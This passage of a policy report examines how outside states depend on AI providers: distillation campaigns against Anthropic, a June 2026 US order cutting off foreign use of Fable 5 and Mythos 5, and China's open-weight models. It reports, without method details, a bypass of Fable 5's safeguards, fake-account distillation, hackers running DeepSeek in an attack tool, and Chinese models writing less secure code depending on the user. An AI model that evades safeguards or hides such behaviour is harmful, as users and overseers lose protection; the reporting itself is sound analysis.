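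DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, accounts for only 150,000 of the exchanges with Claude in Anthropic's February post, less than 1% of the total. So few exchanges are unlikely to explain much of a frontier model's abilities, though DeepSeek may also have drawn on OpenAI's models, as OpenAI alleges. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could plausibly have made a real difference in programming and the use of software tools, the areas Anthropic says MiniMax targeted.

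Anthropic's other worry is that a model built by illicit distillation is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, so that dangerous abilities spread without protection. This argument is only partly convincing, because a student learns from the answers in its training data. If the teacher refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, no explanation goes into the data, and the teacher's safeguards protect the copy to some extent. But a student can still learn general skills such as programming from harmless answers, and a model that programs well is useful to somebody who wants to break into computers. The student's developer may then add no refusals of its own, or may publish the weights, which lets anyone remove the refusals it did add.

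### The providers' defences

In February Anthropic said it was automatically detecting suspicious patterns, sharing warning signs with other AI companies and cloud providers, and working to make its answers less useful as training material. It also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it said fraudsters exploited most often. Genuine students and small companies must now provide more proof, and some of those in poorer countries will find it harder to produce the right documents.

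Anthropic went further in October, according to Zhou, cutting the quotas of suspected copiers, banning tens of thousands of accounts and starting to charge for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing usable. The company claimed that its measures had reduced the amount of reasoning text outsiders could extract by 90 to 99%. It also acknowledged lost revenue, large engineering costs and possible disruption for legitimate users.

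Anthropic put the rate of false alarms below 0.1%. If that applies to accounts, a provider with a million honest customers would wrongly flag up to a thousand of them. Today those customers can probably switch to another company. But Anthropic wants other American providers and cloud platforms to adopt similar defences, because otherwise the copying will move to the least protected service. That reasoning is sound, but similar defences would also make an innocent customer who looks suspicious to one provider more likely to look suspicious to all of them, leaving that customer with fewer alternatives.

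### What the blocked users lost

OpenAI's block in 2024 caused limited losses for developers in China. Alibaba and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, were offering migration plans before it took effect, DIGITIMES reported. In the dependence sum, *T*, the wait for a working substitute, was probably a matter of weeks, and much of the loss in that time came from switching. The absence of American services also spurred the growth of Chinese models, according to RTÉ. Since then, Chinese developers have published many open-weight models, which no company can switch off for users in China or abroad.

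The substitutes were not perfect, as shown best by how hard people worked to keep using the originals. Alibaba develops its own Qwen models, yet its Singapore subsidiary still bought from OpenAI. If Anthropic's allegations are true, Alibaba also ran thousands of fake accounts. Some ordinary users in China still reach ChatGPT and Claude too. This evidence is not enough to estimate *S*, the continuing monthly shortfall, but *S* was evidently above zero for companies working at the frontier. It may have been close to zero for an office that wanted its letters translated.

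Distillation reduces the shortfall, but developers who use it still depend on the companies whose models they copy. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. Anthropic's account of MiniMax fits this warning. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during the alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A developer that loses access keeps what it has gained from copying, but falls behind again when the next model comes out.

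Most outside states would be worse placed than China. A firm in Cuba or Belarus, both missing from OpenAI's list, has no domestic company like Alibaba to offer it a migration plan, so it depends on what foreign companies, including Chinese ones, choose to sell or publish. Even so, a ban by one company harms its customers fairly little while competitors keep selling. A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore that lost Claude could still buy from OpenAI or Google.

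## The June 2026 US order that cut off foreign users

A government order is harder to get around than one company's ban. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That night Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. The research firm Gartner said the order was the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

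### One model with two levels of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released both on 9 June but put much stronger safeguards on Fable 5, which it sold to the general public. Some of these safeguards come from training the model to decline dangerous requests. Others are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block it if it looks like help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error.

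Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic says the model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only a few organisations that Anthropic trusted could use it, and only for defence.

These organisations belonged to Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had started in early April by giving about 50 partners an earlier version of the model, Mythos Preview. The partners used it to look for weaknesses in their own software before attackers found them. By the start of June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements to get access. The Financial Times named 14 of the countries,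 among them France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and India, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

Glasswing was an unusual form of metered access because Anthropic chose the recipients based on how much damage an attack on them could do. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Much of what the partners gained was also a lasting output, like a downloaded protein structure, since a repaired flaw stays repaired after access ends. But programmers keep writing code with new flaws, so a water company that used the model this year would want it next year too.

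The project's main risk was that someone would use the model to attack software instead of repairing it. Keeping the model on Anthropic's servers and vetting each user reduced that risk, though perhaps not for long. Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He wrote that the company must apply for a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer" of the models to any destination or any foreign person, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). The requirement applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The department gave the company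 90 minutes to comply, according to a law firm's overview on Mondaq.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The same day, Anthropic apologised for the disruption in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and said its other models would not be affected.

Shutting off a model also affects people who never chose to use it, since they may have been using it unknowingly through another company's product. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises businesses to look for Fable 5 inside sales platforms, programming tools and any software that automatically adopts the newest model.

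### The reasons on each side

The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers described a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The administration thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

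Officials may also have worried that an adversary would copy Mythos by distillation. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions reporting that a group linked to China had gained access to the model, which raised this fear. That account has a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the issue.

If the real concern was distillation by a foreign rival, a ban on foreigners makes some sense. It makes much less sense as a response to weak safeguards, because an American criminal could exploit the same weakness. Export control law restricts access by destination and nationality, so a government that uses it ends up banning foreigners whether or not they are the problem.

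Anthropic disputed the facts behind the order, saying that the reported method was narrow and revealed only minor flaws, which weaker models could also find. It later tested several such models, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that a US order could not have switched off. Before the launch, Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms. It argued that no safeguard is perfect, so applying the same standard to every company would stop all frontier releases.

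Anthropic also objected to the process. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the problem small. It says researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong both before and after the June changes. That gives its position some support, although the account of their conclusion is Anthropic's. The objection to the process is easier to accept, because an official with good evidence could have included it in the letter.

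### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. It used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. Kessler said that these letters do not need the same review, and this one did not go through it.

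The letter cited two legal provisions. One lets the government impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other requires licences when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will use an item, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The second provision concerns a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered the whole world, a choice that Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls odd.

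The essay's main doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Giving a foreign engineer the model's weights would probably qualify. But a Fable 5 user gets only answers, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In 2016 it also said that potential access to a technology is not, by itself, a release.

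The government could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release. The essay's answer is that the regulations exclude finished software programs from the deemed export rule, even though programmers can sometimes work backwards from them to the source code. The argument is reasonable, but distilling a model may be much more practical than reconstructing a large program, and courts have little guidance on the point.

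Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Anthropic chose to negotiate instead, and the order ended a week after Legion filed. Doubts about the law therefore offer an outside state little reassurance. A company that ignored the letter would have risked criminal and civil penalties, and a foreign ministry cannot make a company take that risk.

### How the controls ended

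On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. The list covered around 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). So a French engineer could use Mythos 5 at an approved American power company but not at a power company in France. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in force.

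On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Lutnick said the department withdrew them because the company had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models".

Anthropic said that, as part of the terms, it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. It also promised to let the government test important new models and their safeguards before release, report serious misuse quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

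All of these promises were made to the United States. A programmer in Brazil regained access to Fable 5, but it refused more of her ordinary work than before, under a deal Brazil had no part in. A state with decision rights could at least have argued over the terms.

Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer. When the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other partners at home and abroad. It no longer needed a licence to serve them, but it evidently still wanted the government's agreement.

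### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI also limited access to new models on the day of Lutnick's second letter. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, but only a small group of trusted partners could use them. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. The Next Web (2026) reported that there were about 20 partners and that the government approved each by name. The limits covered even Luna, the cheapest of the three models. OpenAI said this should not become the normal procedure, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including "global partners".

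Accounts differ on how much choice OpenAI had. OpenAI says the government made a request. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) says the government appeared to strong-arm the company, and later says that it barred the release and then removed the restriction. Whether officials asked or ordered may not have mattered much, because OpenAI had seen two weeks earlier what could happen to a company that displeased the Commerce Department.

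Withholding a new model does less immediate damage than switching off an old one, because customers have not yet built anything on it. OpenAI's foreign customers kept using GPT-5.5, though they lost time. But withholding a model is also a less visible way to exclude them. The order to Anthropic produced a letter that journalists could publish and Legion could challenge in court, while OpenAI's foreign customers had only a company blog post to object to.

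### The allies' response

The order came days before leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met at Evian in France. DW reported that Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. The Russian site vc.ru cites a New York Post report in which an administration official said that exempting even G7 allies would make no sense. It also cites Politico, which was told by the spokesman for Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, that Britain had not asked for an exemption.

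Much of this comes from unnamed officials, and a government that has just been refused has good reason to say it never asked. Later events are consistent with the reports of a refusal. The first approved list contained US organisations, and Fable 5 came back everywhere at the same time. The worldwide return roughly matches what officials said in mid-June, that any retreat was more likely to apply globally, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

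At the summit, G7 leaders and Lutnick also discussed a longer-term arrangement that would give "trusted partners" broader access to advanced models, partly to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* cites a source who said the partners could be countries or companies. If Germany were a trusted partner, it could decide which of its hospitals got access, but if the partners were companies, Washington or the developer would decide.

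India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models at the summit. The European Commission warned that controls should not discriminate. Some European lawmakers described the American power to cut off foreign users as a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI.

Many of the loudest objections came from Americans. More than 170 technology executives signed an open letter warning that the restrictions deprived cyber defenders of their strongest tools while China advanced. Kerry (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, pointed out in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the administration was also trying to persuade other countries to buy American AI. Kerry thinks the order made those sales harder because foreign buyers were already frustrated with American technology and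 wanted more independence from it.

Some business users drew the same conclusion. Andrew Bloster, a manager at the software security firm Black Duck, said security leaders worldwide were now wary of depending on models that a supplier could pull from the global market. He doubted that Fable 5's return would be enough to win back their trust, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

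This anger gave allies little bargaining power. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models, especially open ones, would be an attractive backup for some uses. But he thought no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider.

### What the cut-off cost

For most users of Fable 5, the loss was small. Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, and other companies' models were available the same evening, so *T*, the wait for a working substitute in the dependence sum, was close to zero. The remaining loss was *S*, the substitute's shortfall relative to Fable 5, over less than three weeks, plus the trouble of switching. Fable 5 had also been on the market for only three days, so few customers could have retrained staff or rebuilt software around it.

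Some customers lost more. Legion claims that its business was significantly affected when its Canadian teams lost access. Axios reported that the removal also weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. Mythos 5 users had no equally strong public model to switch to, although Anthropic promised that its other models would be unaffected, which seems to include Mythos Preview.

The June 2026 order therefore shows how quickly a host state can cut off foreign users, but not how much harm a cut-off can do. The damage would have been far greater if the order had covered every model from every American developer, or had come after foreign tax offices and hospitals had used Fable 5 for five years. The government's legal theory is not obviously limited to new models, because if sending an answer to a foreigner is an export, that would include answers from older models such as Opus 4.8.

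The administration had also cut off American companies by accident, which gave them a strong reason to lobby for a quick settlement. Foreign customers benefited from that pressure without having to lobby themselves.

Outside states can't rely on American businesses to complain next time. During the episode, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. Mondaq's overview presumes this was done to comply with the order. A provider that knows its customers' nationalities can cut off foreign users and keep serving everyone else, which would give American businesses much less reason to complain. If the company could comply better, the threat against outside states would be easier to carry out and therefore more credible.

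### Access since July

After the controls were withdrawn, there was no general rule about which foreigners could use the newest American models. Kessler told Congress in July that the current framework was an executive order Trump had signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Under the order, developers can give the government up to 30 days with a new model before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. The order says it does not create compulsory licensing.

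Participation is voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to take part. Kessler told Congress that they now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Outside states have even more reason to complain, since they don't receive these letters and may learn of one only when the service stops.

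Anthropic's next release, Mythos 5.1, came in September and at first went only to vetted US organisations, according to Minval Politika, an Azerbaijani outlet relaying the British press. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards, did not get to test the new model before release. The White House's cyber office had asked companies to have new models checked in the United States first and to give allies access afterwards, according to Politico, as relayed by the Greek site Reporter.gr.

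The request did not ban all cooperation. The institute had early access to OpenAI's new model, Astra, before its release that month. But British officials worried that the exclusion from Mythos 5.1 was the start of a trend. The Financial Times had already reported in August that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to advanced models.

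In October Washington dropped its request, according to a Telegraph report cited by Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that the change followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Companies could again let the institute test models before release.

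Britain recovered its testers' early access this way, which is much narrower than a right for British hospitals or banks to use the models. It also had something to offer in return. Its institute, which has an annual budget of about £66 million, is among the world's leading testers of frontier models, so American developers learn something useful by giving it access. Most outside states have no such institute, and their ministers would have had a weaker case to make in Washington.

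## China's open-weight models

The June 2026 order took effect within hours because the models ran on Anthropic's own servers. Such an order could not have stopped a model that a foreign user had already downloaded. Since 2025, Chinese laboratories have consistently published the strongest open-weight models, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, while the leading American firms have kept their best models closed. An outside state that wants a capable model no supplier can switch off will therefore usually start with a Chinese one.

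### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer publishes weights by putting the files on a public website. Each download is an exact copy that works without any connection to the developer and can itself be copied. If the developer deletes the original, the other copies keep working, and anyone who has one can put it back online. A court could order a website to remove the files, but nobody has a list of everyone who already holds a copy.

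The developer of an open-weight model keeps some legal control through the licence, which may limit modification and redistribution (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). The developer can sue a company that breaks the terms, but it can't stop the model from running, and it could do little against a foreign ministry that ignored the licence.

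Mistakes in published weights are also permanent. Anthropic hosts Fable 5, so it could apply its new classifier to every user at once. A developer that has published its weights can release a safer version, but people who prefer the old one will keep it. Testing before release therefore matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which developers open each model only as far as a rigorous risk assessment supports.

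### What a downloader gains

Users who run an open-weight model themselves can keep using it whatever its developer or a foreign government decides, and they keep their own records. In January a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it. The Atlantic Council explains that OpenAI could comply because the conversations were on its servers. A tax office that runs a model on its own machines creates no such archive in another country.

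Anyone who downloads a model can also examine it, running the same test on the same version for years without the developer knowing what they are looking for. This is useful because some Chinese models have odd faults. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites independent tests in which several wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. But nobody can yet rule out every hidden behaviour by inspecting a model's weights, so inspection reduces the need to trust the developer but doesn't remove it.

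Finally, a downloader can change the model. Many governments do this because it costs far less than training one from scratch. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of the projects are building language models, and 40 of those disclose their approach. Nineteen build on existing open weights, 17 train from scratch and 4 do both. More than half of the 40 therefore rely at least partly on a model someone else chose to publish, though not always a Chinese one.

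### What the weights leave out

A state that downloads an open-weight model still needs hardware to run it. Laptops that went on sale this autumn with 128 gigabytes of memory can run models of roughly 120 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion. Even in a common compressed format that uses half a byte per parameter, its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of eleven such laptops. Running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). A poor state may end up renting that hardware from a foreign cloud company, which can close the state's account.

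The training data, the software that prepared the data and the training code usually stay with the developer, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A downloader can train the finished model further but can't repeat the original training. It also doesn't get the engineers who know which experiments failed, and it has to get the next version of the model from someone else.

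The developer of a downloaded model also has no duty to fix it or publish a successor. The model lacks information about events after its training unless someone connects it to a newer source.

### From DeepSeek to Kimi K3

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model that reasoned through problems step by step. The model performed much better than foreign observers had expected from China. Alibaba's Qwen models, many of them small enough to run on modest hardware, then spread widely. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, published its GLM series, and Moonshot AI published its Kimi series.

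Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July 2026. Within a day it replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking for one kind of programming, the first Chinese model to do so, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Three days after K3, Alibaba previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max and promised to publish its weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model in August.

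Webster suggests several reasons why Chinese companies give away models that are expensive to develop. Open releases win start-ups attention, investors and staff. Chinese companies are short of chips, so they struggle to serve many users while also training the next model, and publishing the weights lets others run the models on their own computers. Users of Qwen may also buy other services from Alibaba's cloud business. The Chinese government gains goodwill abroad and a cheap competitor to American firms, whose government restricts China's access to chips.

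These reasons may not last. A company that acquires enough chips to serve the world may prefer to charge for access. Beijing has also never promised unconditional openness. President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July that countries should encourage open source, but he also called for security and control. Webster thinks the government had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control, though some observers took Xi's support for open source as a final decision.

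### Use outside China

*Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* (Kaffee and Longpre, 2025) examines downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. American companies' models once accounted for well over half of open-weight downloads. Their share fell first as hobbyists and independent developers became more important, and then from early 2025 as downloads of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models grew very quickly. Downloads are easier to measure than use, but they are a rough measure of it, because one automated system can fetch the same file every day while a company that downloads it once may serve millions of people.

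Some American companies use these models. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service agent. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and a co-founder of DoorDash said the delivery company sends some internal tasks to Kimi. The Republican chairmen of two House committees wrote to all three companies this year as part of an investigation into American use of Chinese AI. A US government website also used an Alibaba model to let people search proposed federal regulations.

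Airbnb says that its AI work runs overwhelmingly on American models and that it uses Chinese ones only through approved American hosts. This arrangement keeps its data away from China and prevents Alibaba from switching the model off.

In October the three most-used models on OpenRouter, measured by tokens, were all Chinese. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many different models. Its customers can switch models easily, so price probably matters more to them than to most buyers. The figures exclude use outside OpenRouter, such as by a bank that pays OpenAI directly or a ministry that runs Qwen on its own servers. Tokens also measure the volume of text rather than its value or the number of users. The ranking is good evidence that Chinese models are popular with price-conscious developers, but not that they lead the world market.

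Some American critics of China fear that Beijing is using cheap models to make American companies dependent. Dependence on open weights is less worrying than dependence on a hosted service, since Airbnb, for example, would keep the model it has. But a company that had built its products around Kimi would have to find an alternative if Moonshot stopped publishing weights and American firms offered none that were comparable.

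### Attacks that used DeepSeek

Hackers like open weights for some of the same reasons that government ministries do. Hackers can run the model privately, change its settings and keep using it even after someone discovers what they are doing.

The clearest recent case is a China-linked group that combined an automated attack program with DeepSeek and a second commercial model, as the American security company CrowdStrike reported in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). In the 11 days from 17 October, the group attacked organisations in at least 14 countries, according to The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026). It targeted more than 200 organisations in all, including foreign ministries, telecommunications providers and American defence companies. Most of these attempts may have failed. CrowdStrike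 confirmed that the group had acted inside nine organisations' networks, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

The case shows that a Chinese model helped real attackers, but it is weaker evidence against publishing weights. Press accounts do not say whether the group ran DeepSeek from downloaded weights or through a paid service. The attack program can apparently also connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a human directed the operation throughout. If the group works for the Chinese state, it could probably have used an unpublished Chinese model.

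Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) says state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine work and to write malware. AI may well have caused much of that increase, but the before-and-after comparison doesn't show how much, or how much depended on open weights.

The stronger objection to open weights is that they could help criminals, who have no government laboratory to supply them. Google's researchers have seen extortion gangs use the same attack program since late August. A provider could notice a gang using its hosted model and close the account, but nobody can cut off a gang that runs its own copy. The program's author withdrew the original code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition. Copies of a model's weights would also keep circulating if its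 developer withdrew them.

Chinese developers have begun to reduce the hacking abilities of some new models. That does nothing to the older ones.

### What defenders and small states gain

Open weights also help defenders. A hospital can use a downloaded model to look for weaknesses in its own software without telling a foreign company where they are. That model would have kept working during the June cut-off, when users of Mythos 5 lost access. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 for security risks and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before releasing the model's weights, which gave some defenders a head start.

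Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues for open-weight models by comparing them to open-source software, which anyone can study and improve, and which now supports most of the internet and many US military systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also argues that open systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones.

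The analogy between open-weight models and open-source software is limited. When a volunteer finds a flaw in open-source software, others can read the faulty line, correct it and send everyone the repair. A model's flaws can't be traced to a line of code in this way, and the people most likely to misuse the model will refuse the repair. An attacker using the model also needs only one unrepaired flaw, while a health ministry using it has to find and repair flaws across hundreds of old systems, often with a handful of staff. So once the weights are public, a small state may well be better off having them, but still be in more danger than before anyone published them.

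Open-weight models have a political benefit. *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*, in the Hindustan Times, argues that they end the reliance on a single supplier that would let one government switch off another country's AI overnight. This is true of any model a state has already downloaded and can afford to run.

### The American debate

American officials can restrict what American companies do with Chinese weights, but they can't take back files that have already been released. So far they have avoided new restrictions. In November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a milder rule requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to people who knew of the talks. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

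Industry mostly opposes restrictions. Nearly 150 companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, signed a letter against new limits on open weights, and Hindustan Times noted that many had a stake in the result. Nvidia, for instance, sells more chips if many small developers run their own models. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater risk at present is government favouring one kind of AI over another.

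Anthropic did not sign, although its chief executive also rejects a ban. Anthropic (2026) says its main concern is what an authoritarian state could do with powerful AI, whether or not that state publishes the weights. It thinks the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army. The argument is sound, but it supports remedies that suit Anthropic, such as limits on chips for its Chinese competitors.

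The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American laboratories an exemption from antitrust law, which they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. This would be more useful to outside states than any restriction on Chinese models, because it would give them a second source of open-weight models. American companies already publish some weights, including Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron, but these releases are voluntary and nobody can plan around them.

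The US government could still do real harm to foreign users of these models by cutting off the computers they run them on. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. If a Chilean company runs GLM on rented American servers, Z.ai can't withdraw the model, but Washington could order the servers' owner to stop renting them out.

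### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them concerning AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. According to The Wire China, the Commerce Ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in early July to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, with options as strong as a ban on public release.

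The draft bans exports of some technologies outright, including AI that writes and mutates malicious code. For the most advanced general models, it requires a licence to export the weights, the source code and the methods of training. ChinaTalk identifies three thresholds, any one of which brings a model under the rule:

- **Training compute** of at least $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. No published Chinese model is near this. The largest used about $2 \times 10^{25}$, a fifth as much.
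- **Size** of at least 2 trillion parameters. By 20 October four Chinese models had reached it, including Kimi K3 and two versions of Qwen3.8.
- **A place in the world's top ten** on measures such as performance, safety or volume of use. The draft names no ranking body, so officials could include almost any popular model.

Reports differ on which models the size and ranking tests cover. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says the tests apply to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or social stability. Shivam treats such models as a separate group. If the Straits Times is right, a huge model trained only on ordinary public text might not be covered.

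The size threshold will matter more each year. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, and several competitors' models are already near or above 1 trillion.

The draft would still allow open-weight releases. In answers to reporters, the Commerce Ministry said that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain, and that companies publishing AI openly would get automatic licences almost as soon as they filed. It also promised easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July. Exports to non-members may take longer.

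Selling access through an API would not count as exporting the model. Installing a covered model abroad would, though a Chinese company using its own foreign cloud could get an automatic licence. Beijing would therefore require licences for installed models, which nobody can withdraw, but not for API access, which the supplier can cut off. This makes sense for a government that wants to keep control, but it is bad for outside states, which would find it easiest to buy the Chinese AI that they could most easily lose.

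Companies had to start registering covered exports at once, without waiting for the final rules. ChinaTalk thinks this will give officials better data for deciding what to license. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and foreign licensing by 22 October, according to a state broadcaster's account relayed in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The broadcaster had every reason to report a smooth start, and officials can later restrict licences that they now grant automatically. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security saw the draft rules as a sign that Beijing's long support for open weights might be shifting.

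### A Qwen flagship without weights

Alibaba released its new flagship model, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November, the day after the public consultation ended, but kept the weights private. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, which is above the draft's size threshold, and costs $1.50 per million input tokens. Alibaba promised smaller versions soon. Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* connects the model's stronger security measures with worries about open weights and cyberattacks.

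Alibaba had a commercial motive to keep Qwen4-Max closed, since anyone who downloads a flagship model can run it without paying Alibaba. Ding and Anderson report the decision as part of a wider retreat by Chinese developers after the government proposed its draft rules. But the draft offers automatic licences for open releases, so Alibaba could probably have published the model. Stan contrasts Qwen4-Max with earlier open flagships, but Alibaba had already kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025.

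The motive makes little difference to a foreign user. Alibaba could stop publishing its best model without breaking a contract, because it had never been obliged to release the next one.

### The stock and the flow

An outside state that relies on open weights can keep using the models already published, because nobody can withdraw them. It has no assurance of getting future models, since a company or its government can stop releasing new ones at any time. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that uncritical adoption of Chinese open models just replaces one dependency with another. That is right about future models, but it overlooks how much safer published weights are than a hosted service.

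The dependence sum shows the difference. If the flow stops, a state with the weights and the chips to run them has no months without a working model, so *T* is zero. Its loss comes from *S*, the monthly shortfall against the newer models it would otherwise have received. Suppose the shortfall grows by a fixed amount *g* each month. Over *H* months the total is:

$$D = \sum_{t=1}^{H} g\,t = \frac{g\,H(H+1)}{2}$$

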